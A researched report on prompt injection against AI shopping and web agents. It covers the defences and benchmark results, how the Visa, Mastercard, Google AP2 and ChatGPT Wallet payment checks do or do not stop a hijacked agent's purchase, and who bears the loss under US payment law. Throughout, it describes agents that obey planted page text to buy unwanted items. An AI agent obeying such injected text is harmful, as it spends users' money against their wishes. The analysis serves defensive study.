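Another approach lets the agent see the page but hides the parts that strangers wrote. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace those parts with labels such as "user comment" or "advertisement". The agent can still see the page's layout and decide what to do next. To learn something about a hidden review, it asks a quarantined model, which may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so the answer cannot contain an instruction.

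On ten websites built for the test, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack succeeded in a separate security test. But the method relies on the site's owner being trustworthy, and somebody has to identify which parts of a page came from outsiders. The researchers needed 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of the three real sites they labelled by hand. When they had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with the text removed, its labels mostly agreed with those made by people.

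A false number can mislead an agent even though it contains no instruction. Zverev and colleagues tested masking against an attacker who controls everything the quarantined model returns, and between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded. Their own system, SPIDES, avoids this by tracking what the agent has read. The agent may reveal a hidden passage, but the harness then treats its decisions as possibly influenced by a stranger and asks the user before any action that might use the user's account on a trusted site.

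SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The tests assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, but real users would let some attacks through.

### AgentDyn: tasks that cannot be planned in advance

The benchmarks have favoured fixed plans. According to an analysis cited by Chow and colleagues, no task in WebArena, the source of Baya's tests, requires an agent to take new steps from untrusted content. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan mid-task.

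Li and colleagues built AgentDyn in February 2026 to test the opposite case. It has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases, covering shopping, work on the software site GitHub, and everyday activities such as paying bills. Every task requires the agent to adjust its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. A task takes about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo.

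The researchers tested ten defences. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
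| PromptGuard2 | Detector | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the permitted tools during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start and checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
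| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0% | 0% |

The defences mostly either let many attacks through or kept the agent from doing much of its work. With PromptGuard2, the agent completed 60% of tasks when there was no attack but only 20.8% during attacks, because PromptGuard2 discarded any tool result it flagged, along with the information the agent needed. Meta SecAlign had perhaps the best balance, though one attack in eleven still succeeded.

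CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its score of zero successful attacks is almost meaningless here. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to its fixed program. Their set-up may also have contributed, because they told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, and CaMeL relies on such requests when a policy is uncertain. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would need its own extensive policies.

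Li and colleagues also used one old, well-known type of attack and deliberately chose older models, because newer ones had probably learned to resist it in training. The success rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about current products. The completion rates for designs that fix a plan are more informative, because even a newer model cannot include a step it cannot foresee.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, and the shop's checkout page tells customers to log in first with a code sent by email. The user never mentioned a login or a code. An agent that ignores every instruction in a web page will fail at the checkout, as will a detector that flags every such instruction. Treating all instructions this way does very little harm in AgentDojo, because nearly all the instructions in its data are attacks, whereas most instructions on the web help people use the site.

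An experienced planner might include a branch for logging in, much as Foerster and colleagues' planner prepared for cookie notices, but it cannot prepare for everything a shop might ask. The agent also can't tell from the wording alone whether an instruction is legitimate. A request to enter a code is normal in the shop's checkout form but suspicious in a customer's review, so the agent needs to know who wrote each part of the page. Labels from website operators, like those SPIDES relies on, could provide this information.

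Even perfect labels would not help with a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says". The user wants the agent to take instructions from the email, and Chow and colleagues accept that a program fixed in advance cannot support this.

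## Payment checks for purchases by agents

When a hijacked agent tries to spend its user's money, the shop, card network and bank all check the payment for fraud, but they designed most of their checks for human buyers. Since April 2025, Mastercard, Google, Visa and OpenAI have each introduced checks for agents. The new checks help establish which agent is paying and what its user approved, but they are much less useful for finding out whether planted text influenced the purchase.

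### Familiar signals that no longer help

When a person buys something online, the shop and the bank can examine the device, the location suggested by its internet address, and how the buyer types and moves around the site. A purchase from an unknown phone in another country looks riskier than one from a laptop the customer has used for three years. If the bank is suspicious, it can ask the buyer for further verification, such as a one-time code or approval in its app.

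A buyer's device, location and logins are good signals for detecting a stranger who has stolen a card. An agent in the user's own browser shares all three with the user, so its purchases look normal even when it has been hijacked. An agent that runs on its maker's servers connects from a data centre, on a machine the customer has never used, so even an honest purchase may look like fraud. In both cases, the agent does the typing and clicking, so they reveal little about the user.

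Shops also try to keep out unwanted bots. Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet address and by the line of text in which a browser identifies itself. An attacker can fake both. Visa (2025) warned that bot detection can block legitimate agents, and that shops can lose sight of the customer behind the agent. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers ban agents altogether.

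A challenge from the bank still helps, provided it reaches the user and not the agent. A code sent by email might not help, because the agent may be able to read the mailbox, as Comet did in the Reddit attack. An approval request in a banking app is safer, although a user who is expecting to pay for shoes may approve it without checking the details. The bank can also still compare the seller, amount and delivery address with the customer's earlier purchases, but spending $45 at an unfamiliar shoe shop is not unusual.

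### Visa: a signature from a registered agent

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, having developed it with Cloudflare. The developer of an agent registers with Visa and holds a secret key, while Visa publishes a matching public key in a directory. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign its requests to a shop's website. Cloudflare can then check each request on the shop's behalf, roughly as follows:

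1. It finds the signature and fetches the matching public key from the directory.
2. It confirms that the signature has not expired. The sample request in Lohe and Allen's article is valid for one hour.
3. It confirms that the request's unique number has not appeared before, so that nobody can copy an old request and send it again.
4. It reads a tag that shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.
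5. It uses the public key to verify that the signature matches the request.

The signature covers the shop's web address and the particular page, so it is useless on another site. Agents can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer, which restores some of the lost information. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes validating the signature as the merchant's primary task.

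A valid signature proves to the shop that the request came from a registered agent and that nobody has altered the signed parts. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) also claims that a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". A hijack undermines that claim, because a registered agent following planted instructions still has access to its key and signs correctly. The shop sees a valid request from a recognised agent, even though the user never wanted the purchase.

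The protocol is more useful against a criminal who builds a bot and passes it off as a well-known agent, because the bot does not have the key. It could also help a shop trace a run of disputed orders to one agent product and block only that product.

### Mastercard: a token tied to one agent

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It uses payment tokens, which are numbers that stand in for a card, so the agent never handles the real card number. Agents must be registered and verified before they can pay, according to the launch statement reprinted by FF News. *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, an article by the payments company Eco, adds that each token belongs to a specific agent and has limits for each session and each merchant.

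Agent Pay uses signed requests like Visa's, with a separate directory of registered agents. Mastercard promised banks "enhanced visibility" of agent payments, which could replace some of the signals they have lost. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season* reported that Mastercard planned to enable the programme for all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, and Eco writes that it did so in November.

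The card network and the bank can use this kind of token to verify that a registered agent is using a credential issued to it. The token also makes theft less rewarding, because a thief who copies it cannot easily use it elsewhere.

How well a payment token's limits protect against a hijacked agent depends on who sets them and when. If a token works only at Shop A, a hijacked agent cannot use it to pay a fraudster's shop. But if the agent can request a new token for whichever shop it chooses, an attacker who controls the agent can make it request one for the fraudster's shop.

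### Google: a mandate that records the user's terms

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, is now continuing the work. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treat every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software must therefore carry out all the checks, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to deal with customers.

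AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the user's approval into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate records what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The Payment Mandate records what the agent may pay, and goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the credential provider, which is often a digital wallet. The user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Descriptions of the first version use different names, including Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

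If the user is present, the shop signs the finished basket, and the user sees and approves it. Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the signed basket. Any later change to the basket would change this code, and the mandates would no longer match.

The user can also approve a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The process then has four steps:

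1. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing limits, such as a list of permitted sellers, a list of permitted items and a maximum amount.
2. The user reads the limits on the trusted surface, approves them with a fingerprint or similar check, and leaves.
3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that particular basket with its own key.
4. The shop checks the seller and the items against the open mandate. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee. If either finds a limit it does not recognise, it must treat the check as failed.

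In one worked example, the user lets the agent buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200. The permission lasts an hour, and the agent spends $199.

A mandate therefore gives the shop and the payment companies proof of the terms that the user approved. The designers argue that if injected text steers an agent towards a bad product, the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". That is true only if the terms are strict, but every limit is optional. A mandate that sets only a maximum amount lets the agent buy anything from anyone up to that amount.

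The agent also drafts the terms, so if it has already read a malicious page, it may propose the attacker's shop as a permitted seller. Only the user can prevent this, by reading the screen. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 and concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one of the five ways a company might set up the system. No complete public deployment was available, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks on it covering all eight.

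AP2 allows for missing signals by including an optional field for risk information in its *Payment Mandate*. The trusted surface collects this information, such as details of the user's phone, when the user approves. This is useful when the user approves a finished basket, but for a purchase approved in advance, the information describes the user's circumstances at approval, which may be long before any hijack.

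### OpenAI: a biometric check for every purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The agent pays with a token instead of the card details. Steele reports that before each payment, the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.

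The check proves to OpenAI that someone who can unlock the user's device approved this purchase. A hijacked agent would find it much harder to avoid than the confirmations OpenAI trained its earlier agent to request, because planted text cannot supply a fingerprint. The check doesn't prove that the user read the list of items or that the agent chose them honestly.

The new wallet also depends on shops and banks changing their systems. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that websites must not block agents by accident, and that systems for assessing payment risk must be able to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. OpenAI is starting with a small group of users, partly to learn from their experience.

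OpenAI eventually wants users to delegate more of the process. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, Visa said that users would control agent payments through spending limits and required approvals (Schisgall, *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*). If users begin to approve limits instead of individual purchases, they will have to foresee what could go wrong before the agent starts shopping, as they do with AP2's open mandates.

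### Running shoes for up to $120

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one pair of a particular running shoe from Shop A for up to $120. Shop A sells it for $110. While checking reviews, the agent reads an injection that changes one part of the order. The table shows how each check would handle three such changes, with each column covering one check alone. The check in the last column requires the user to approve the finished purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet.

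| Change to the order | Visa's signature | Mastercard's token | AP2 mandate, approved in advance | User's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: the same shoes from a fraudster's shop for $110 | Valid | Refused if the token works only at Shop A | Refused if the mandate names Shop A | Stops it if the user notices the seller |
| Item: different goods from Shop A for $110 | Valid | Accepted | Refused if the mandate names the shoes | Stops it if the user notices the item |
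| Amount: the right shoes from Shop A for $180 | Valid | Refused if the token has a low enough spending limit | Refused if the mandate has the $120 limit | Stops it if the user notices the total |

The amount is the easiest part to protect because the user has set a limit, software at the credential provider can compare it with the price, and the attacker controls neither the limit nor the software. But if the mandate contains only the $120 limit, the fraudster's shop can charge $110 and pass every check. The running-shoe injection that Unit 42 found on the web was for an even smaller purchase, at $45.

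The item is harder to protect because AP2 leaves that check to the shop. An honest shop will refuse a basket that does not match the mandate, but a fraudulent one can skip the check, or put the right shoes in the basket and send a counterfeit. Agentic commerce protocols cannot prevent this fraud by checking signatures. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that neither AP2 nor the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, specifies whether the product shown is the one that arrives. Naming the permitted sellers therefore matters more than naming the item, because it limits the purchase to shops the user has reason to trust.

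A hijacked agent might also try to use one permission several times. Three $119 orders would each be below the limit but would cost $357 in total. AP2 forbids overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it relies heavily on the agent's own software to follow this rule. Credential providers and card networks may reject the extra orders, but the protocol does not require them to. A company that builds an agent can reduce this risk by leaving the signing to ordinary software that the model cannot override.

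A mandate that names the shoes, the shop and the maximum price could stop all three changes in the table, but the user has then made most of the decisions. Someone who asks for "good running shoes under $120" wants the agent to choose the model and the shop. AP2's limit on items uses a list of product identifiers, so the agent would first have to search the web and propose a list. An injection could influence that search, and the user would then approve the attacker's choice. A shop can ask the user to return and confirm when a request is too vague, but a fraudulent shop has no reason to do so.

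Even a fairly strict mandate permits some bad purchases. If it allows both Shop A and Shop B, and an injection gets the agent to pay Shop A $119 for shoes that Shop B sells for $90, the user loses $29 even though the purchase is within every limit. The overpriced lamp in Chrome is an example of the same weakness.

All of these checks also work only if the payment goes through the system that performs them. Many people save a card with a shop they use often. An agent logged in to that shop may be able to order with the saved card, without a mandate or a wallet's fingerprint check. Unless the shop or bank asks for further approval, the order may look exactly like one from the user.

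### No fraud rates to compare

Visa promotes its protocol as a way to reduce fraud, but neither its launch announcement nor its guide to the code gives a fraud rate or a detection rate. AP2's documentation lists the checks software must perform but gives no measure of how many bad purchases they stop. Aviv and colleagues could not measure this in ordinary use because they had no complete public deployment to study in August 2026. ChatGPT Wallet is too new to have a meaningful record of disputes. Without such figures, people outside these companies cannot tell which system stops the most fraud.

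A useful comparison would need both the share of hijacked purchases that get through and the share of honest purchases that the system refuses. The first will be hard to measure because many hijacks may go unrecorded. The second should be easier because users tend to notice when a payment fails, but a company that wants to promote agent shopping has little incentive to publish that figure.

Most of the available descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest in the systems. Visa and Mastercard earn money from card payments, Cloudflare offers the signature checks to its customers, and OpenAI wants people to shop through ChatGPT. These companies are good sources on how their systems work, but their safety claims need outside tests. Aviv and colleagues provide one for AP2. Three of the four researchers work at Ben-Gurion University and the fourth at Intuit, a financial software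 company.

### The mandate as evidence

After a payment has gone through, anyone settling a dispute can match AP2's mandates with signed receipts from the shop and the payment processor to see what the user approved and what the agent bought. The protocol leaves others to decide how long to keep these records and how to use them.

In the running shoes example, the records would help a user whose agent paid $180 under a $120 mandate. They might harm a user whose agent paid a fraudster $110 under a mandate that named no seller, because the user would appear to have fully approved the payment. OpenAI says that purchases through ChatGPT Wallet keep existing card protections for eligible disputes, but a hijacked purchase is covered only if the law or the card company's rules treat it as eligible.

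## A hijacked purchase under US payment law and card rules

Suppose a user in the United States asks a browsing agent to compare reviews of coffee machines. One review page contains an injection, and the agent obeys it by spending $600 on gift cards for a stranger. The user receives nothing and discovers the payment on the next bank statement.

If the agent used a debit card, several payment lawyers would expect the user to lose the whole $600, because the user gave the agent access to the card. The user can argue that the payment was closer to theft, and if that argument succeeds, the bank would have to refund all or nearly all of the money. The user's argument is somewhat stronger with a credit card. Both cases depend on whether the payment counts as "unauthorised", a word that lawmakers defined with lost, stolen and borrowed cards in mind.

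### Whether the user authorised a debit card payment

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that interprets it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

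1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

The user easily meets the third condition because the gift cards went to a stranger. It would be harder to meet if the injection had made the agent send a $600 coffee machine to the user's home. In *New Reg E Liability*, a law firm's post for banks, Lande (2026) expects this condition to be a problem for consumers who dispute an agent's purchases.

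If a consumer gives someone an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account, that person's transfers are not unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". For example, someone who lends a brother a debit card for groceries is also liable if he uses it to buy a television.

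Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's briefing from June 2026, applies the same rule to software. The firm considers it largely settled that people who share their credentials with a human or an AI must bear the consequences. On this view the user loses all $600. Telling the bank that the agent no longer has authority would protect the user only from later payments.

Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, concludes only that such a payment "may not be unauthorized". Neither firm cites a court decision about an AI agent, and both use examples in which the agent makes a mistake, such as booking a flight with an impossibly short connection (Goodwin) or buying a replacement filter at double the price (FBT Gibbons). The brother with the borrowed card is a reasonable comparison for an agent that misreads a request, but it fits the gift cards less well because a stranger chose that purchase.

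The user might argue that the exclusion covers only access given to a "person". Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a corporation or partnership, and software is neither. But this argument can backfire, because an unauthorised transfer must also be initiated by a person other than the consumer. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can reply that it was the user's tool, so the user initiated the payment. The user would then have to show that the attacker initiated it.

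The company behind the agent may also be a person in this sense. A user who links a debit card to that company's wallet has probably furnished the company with an access device. The user has a better case if the agent clicked a "buy" button in the user's own browser, at a shop that had already saved the card. A bank could still argue that a logged-in browser is a "means of access" to the account.

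The user has a better argument based on the attacker's part in the purchase. The exclusion doesn't apply to someone who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) give an example close to a hijack. A consumer gives debit card details to a payment provider to set up a mobile wallet, and a fraudster then hacks into the consumer's phone and pays from the wallet. The CFPB treats this payment as unauthorised, even though the consumer willingly shared the card details with the provider. The user can argue that an injection also takes over software that has access to a card.

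A bank can point out that the fraudster in the example operated the phone, while the attacker in the gift card case only wrote text and the user's own agent made the payment. Banks already distinguish payments made by a thief from payments customers make after a scammer deceives them. The result may therefore depend on whether a court compares the agent to a hacked phone or to a deceived assistant. The hacked phone seems closer, because the user made no decision about the gift cards for a scammer to influence. But the bank can fairly reply that the attacker didn't break into anything.

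The CFPB's answers also have limited force. The bureau issued a compliance aid in the same format in January 2025, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025) noted that such aids are not themselves rules.

Lande also raises the possibility that someone fraudulently induced the user to give the agent the card details by promising that the agent would not make such purchases. This would probably require a false promise from the agent's maker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warn that their defences can fail, so a user of their products would find such a promise hard to prove.

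### How the date of the report changes the loss

If the payment was unauthorised, the user's maximum loss depends on how quickly they report it and whether an access device was lost or stolen. Benton (2025) explains the limits in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The table shows how they apply to the $600 payment.

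| Status of the payment | When the user reports it | Most the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, because the user gave the agent access | Any time | $600 |
| Unauthorised, with no lost or stolen access device | Within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it | $0 |
| Unauthorised, with a lost or stolen access device | Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
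| Unauthorised, with a lost or stolen access device, and made after those two days | Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement | $500 |
| Unauthorised, and made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier unauthorised payment | After the payment | $600 |

In the last two rows, the bank must also establish that an earlier report would have prevented the payment.

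The user in the gift card case still has the card, so the $0 limit seems to fit best. However, a user who avoids the exclusion by arguing that the attacker obtained an access device through fraud is close to saying that the attacker stole it. The bank could then ask for $50, which is still much less than the $600 in dispute.

Delay matters most when an agent keeps making unwanted payments. A user who overlooks the first one on a statement could have to pay for any that follow more than 60 days later. Charges as small as the $3 licence that Zscaler found are especially easy to overlook.

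The bank can't use a user's carelessness to increase these limits. According to Benton, this holds even if the user wrote the PIN on the card. It should also hold if the user ignored the agent maker's warnings or turned off confirmations, though a bank might cite permissive settings as evidence that the user gave the agent broad authority.

A bank must investigate promptly after spoken or written notice, and can't wait for a police report. In 2019, the CFPB found that one bank had failed to investigate properly when it rejected claims because the customers had bought from the same merchant before. That finding could help a user whose hijacked agent orders from a shop where the user is a regular customer.

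### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, or to the amount obtained before the cardholder notified the card issuer if that is less. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

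Actual authority can be express, as when a user tells the agent to buy a particular coffee machine. It can also be implied, which gives the agent some discretion over how to complete the task. Here, the user only asked the agent to compare reviews, so neither form plausibly covers buying gift cards.

Apparent authority is a greater problem for the user. It depends broadly on what the cardholder's conduct reasonably leads someone else to believe. The gift card shop may have seen a returning customer with a saved card, or a valid signed request from a recognised agent, and either could suggest that the agent was allowed to buy. In *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995), the court said that the $50 limit does not cover charges made with actual, implied or apparent authority. State law usually decides whether such authority exists, so users in different states might get different results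 for the same $600 loss.

Regulation E refers only to actual authority, so debit card users have the better rule on this point. But Regulation Z has a broader rule on fraud, under which unauthorised use includes a transaction by someone who obtained the card through fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The user doesn't have to show that the attacker ever had the card number, so the credit card argument avoids a weak point in the debit card one. The card issuer could still reply that the agent, not the attacker, initiated the purchase. It could also cite Regulation Z's comment on relatives and co-workers, which makes the cardholder liable when those people exceed the authority they were given.

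A user who wins may not owe even the $50. A card issuer may charge the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the person using the card. In the CFPB's example, a cardholder owes nothing for an unauthorised internet order that uses only the card number and other details printed on the card. A wallet that requires a fingerprint might meet this condition. It would also create a record that the user approved the purchase, and the damage to the user's case would matter far more than the $50.

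A credit card user can also dispute a charge without showing that the payment was unauthorised. Goodwin points out that cardholders can dispute purchases they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the $600 went to a fraudulent shop that sent nothing, this may be the simplest claim. If a genuine shop sent the gift cards to the address in the order, it delivered what the agent requested, and the user must return to the argument about authority.

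### Visa's rules and the promise of zero liability

The major card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, which is more than federal law requires. Benton notes that if a bank's account agreement includes this promise, the bank can't charge the customer the $50 or $500 that Regulation E would allow. But the promise has exceptions, and it doesn't help a user whose $600 payment counts as authorised.

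When a user does get a refund, the bank usually pays first. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the bank can then try to recover the money from the shop through a chargeback. The shop can contest this by producing enough evidence that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated. In the gift card case, a signed request or mandate might satisfy the network but not override the user's rights under federal law. The bank would then bear the loss.

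Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's public rules then required identity verification and a payment token, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still did not mention agents. According to Goodwin, companies that offer agent payments on Visa's network must register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits on what the user delegated, and keep records.

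According to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, an article in TinyFish, a newsletter about AI agents, Visa has a rule much less favourable to users. It makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This is a secondhand quotation of a single clause, so it doesn't show whether another provision makes an exception for fraud. Read alone, the clause would make the user liable for the $600.

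Federal law limits what such a clause can do. Visa says its rules govern the banks and other financial institutions that take part in its system, so the clause would probably have to be in a card agreement or the agent's terms of service to bind the user. The CFPB does not allow any agreement between a bank and a consumer to make the consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E permits. It also tells banks they cannot rely on network rules that protect consumers less than federal law does.

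Those protections apply only after someone has decided that the transfer was unauthorised, and the clause bears on that decision. If the user is treated as having initiated every payment the agent makes, none of those payments can meet Regulation E's first condition. A bank that relied on the clause in this way would be using a private contract to avoid the federal definition of an unauthorised transfer, and a court might well reject that. But the user's acceptance of the terms could still be evidence of how much authority the agent had.

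The clause may be compatible with the zero-liability promise if Visa intends the clause to cover an agent's mistakes and the promise to cover thefts by strangers. The gift card purchase has features of both. In June 2026, Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said that Visa would ask the same basic questions as in any dispute, about what the consumer intended and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly (Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). He acknowledged that things might change if both were in order but "something happened in the middle". He said that Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent this, but he did not say who would pay if prevention failed.

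American Express reportedly took a more generous approach in April 2026 by covering errors by AI agents. A hijack is an error from the user's point of view, because the agent bought something the user did not request. A card issuer could instead classify it as third-party fraud and apply its ordinary fraud rules. The user would lose the $600 only if the issuer both excluded fraud from its cover for errors and treated the purchase as authorised under its fraud rules.

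### If the agent does not use a card

An attacker may prefer payments that the user cannot reverse. The fake software site that Zscaler found accepted ether as well as cards. FBT Gibbons describes a payment system called x402, which lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. These payments settle immediately and carry no right to a chargeback. In the firm's view, Regulation E's protection for unauthorised transfers does not cover them either. A stablecoin's issuer can sometimes freeze funds, but usually does so only when a court or law enforcement agency asks.

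Wire transfers also give the user less protection. Under state law, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if it was unauthorised. If a hijacked agent could complete the procedure, its user would therefore be in a weak position.

### What banks, shops and regulators want

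The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group whose members include the largest US retail banks, warns in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the usual limits on consumers' liability may not apply when an agent is involved, and that consumers may have to pay for costly mistakes. Its members would gain from that reading, since they would otherwise owe many of the refunds. But the association also presents the possible gap in protection as a problem, and expects customers to complain to their banks whatever the law requires.

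The association considers immediate changes in the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests private network rules that would bind agent developers, shops and banks. Such rules could be adopted faster than legislation and give the user a refund without a court case. They could also deny the user a refund, as the clause quoted from Visa shows, and consumers do not vote on them.

Two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, attended the meeting on which the association based its paper. Participants spoke on condition that their comments not be attributed to them, and the association says that attendance did not imply endorsement. The paper therefore does not show whether either group accepts its reading of Regulation E.

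A bank that refunds a hijacked purchase can try to take the money back from the shop, even if the shop shipped the goods in good faith. The gift card shop would then lose $600, and it probably has no practical way to recover the cards once someone has spent them. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the company behind the agent, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A shop with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose its ability to accept cards. Davis Wright Tremaine expects shops to block agents with their existing fraud tools if they have no reliable way to prove authorisation.

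Goodwin suggests that banks protect themselves in a similar way, by restricting or forbidding the use of their cards with agents. This would prevent some losses but might push users towards payment systems with fewer protections.

Regulators have left the question open. The Consumer Bankers Association found in January 2026 that federal agencies and most states had issued no specific guidance on agent payments, and FBT Gibbons found in April that no regulator had addressed the gap in Regulation E. In August 2025, the CFPB began reconsidering who may obtain financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether that representative owes the consumer a duty of loyalty and care. Its decision will affect which companies can run agents but won't determine who pays for the gift cards.

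Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied ordinary agency law to autonomous AI systems. Goodwin's briefing the following June still relied on general rules for its conclusions about banks. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by Worldpay, which processes payments for shops, also describes the division of losses as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. None of the three cites a decision on whether a logged-in browser counts as an access device that the user furnished, or whether an injection counts as obtaining access by fraud.

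### Telling a hijack from a mistake or a false claim

Even a clear rule would leave the user with a problem of proof. A bank that receives a complaint about $600 in gift cards has to consider at least three explanations. An attacker may have hijacked the agent, the agent may have misunderstood the user, or the user may be lying about a purchase they wanted. Regulation E does not protect a payment that the consumer made with fraudulent intent.

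| Evidence | Who has it | Hijack | Agent's mistake | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | User and agent's maker | Usually unrelated to the purchase | Related, but the agent misread it | Matches the purchase |
| The pages the agent read | Agent's maker, if it kept copies | Contain planted text | Usually contain none | Usually contain none |
| The agent's steps | Agent's maker | Change direction after the planted text | Follow a wrong reading of the request | Follow the request |
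| The delivery details | Shop | Often a stranger's | Usually the user's | The user's or an accomplice's |
| Card, token and signature checks | Bank and card network | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The bank will probably have only the last row and some of the delivery details, and it may have to get those details from the shop. For credit cards, the CFPB suggests comparing a disputed purchase with the customer's earlier ones and checking where the seller delivered it. Gift cards sent to an unknown address would support the user's claim. These checks would not detect a hijack that added a $600 coffee machine to an order for the user's own home, and the bank would probably assume that the user had ordered it by mistake or changed their mind.

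Goodwin warns shops about buyers who regret a purchase and claim a failure of delivery or acceptance. Buyers who use an agent can also blame an injection that never happened. If banks believe every such claim, shops will pay for many dishonest ones. If banks require proof of the injection, honest users will often lose, because the proof is on a stranger's web page and in the records of a company that the bank has no obvious power to question.

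A copy of the page saved at the time of the purchase would be the best evidence. The live page may no longer contain the injection, since about a third of those that Khodayari and colleagues rechecked had already gone. A saved copy shows only that the text was there, so an investigator would also need the agent's record of its steps to see whether it turned to gift cards immediately after reading the text. Because an agent's behaviour varies, it would have to be run many times on the saved page, with and without the injection, to help establish the cause. A dishonest user could also have planted the text, so the investigator would want to know who controlled the page and who received the gift cards.

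Visa's rules, as TinyFish reports them, require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. If a bank sends monthly statements, a payment may be about 30 days old when the statement arrives, and the user then has another 60 days to report it before Regulation E's limits become less favourable. That leaves about a month to investigate before the company can delete the confirmation. With a credit card there may be even less time, because Regulation Z's protection against unauthorised use has no such reporting deadline and the user may report the payment later. Even if the confirmation is still available, it would show only that the agent ordered $600 of gift cards, not why.

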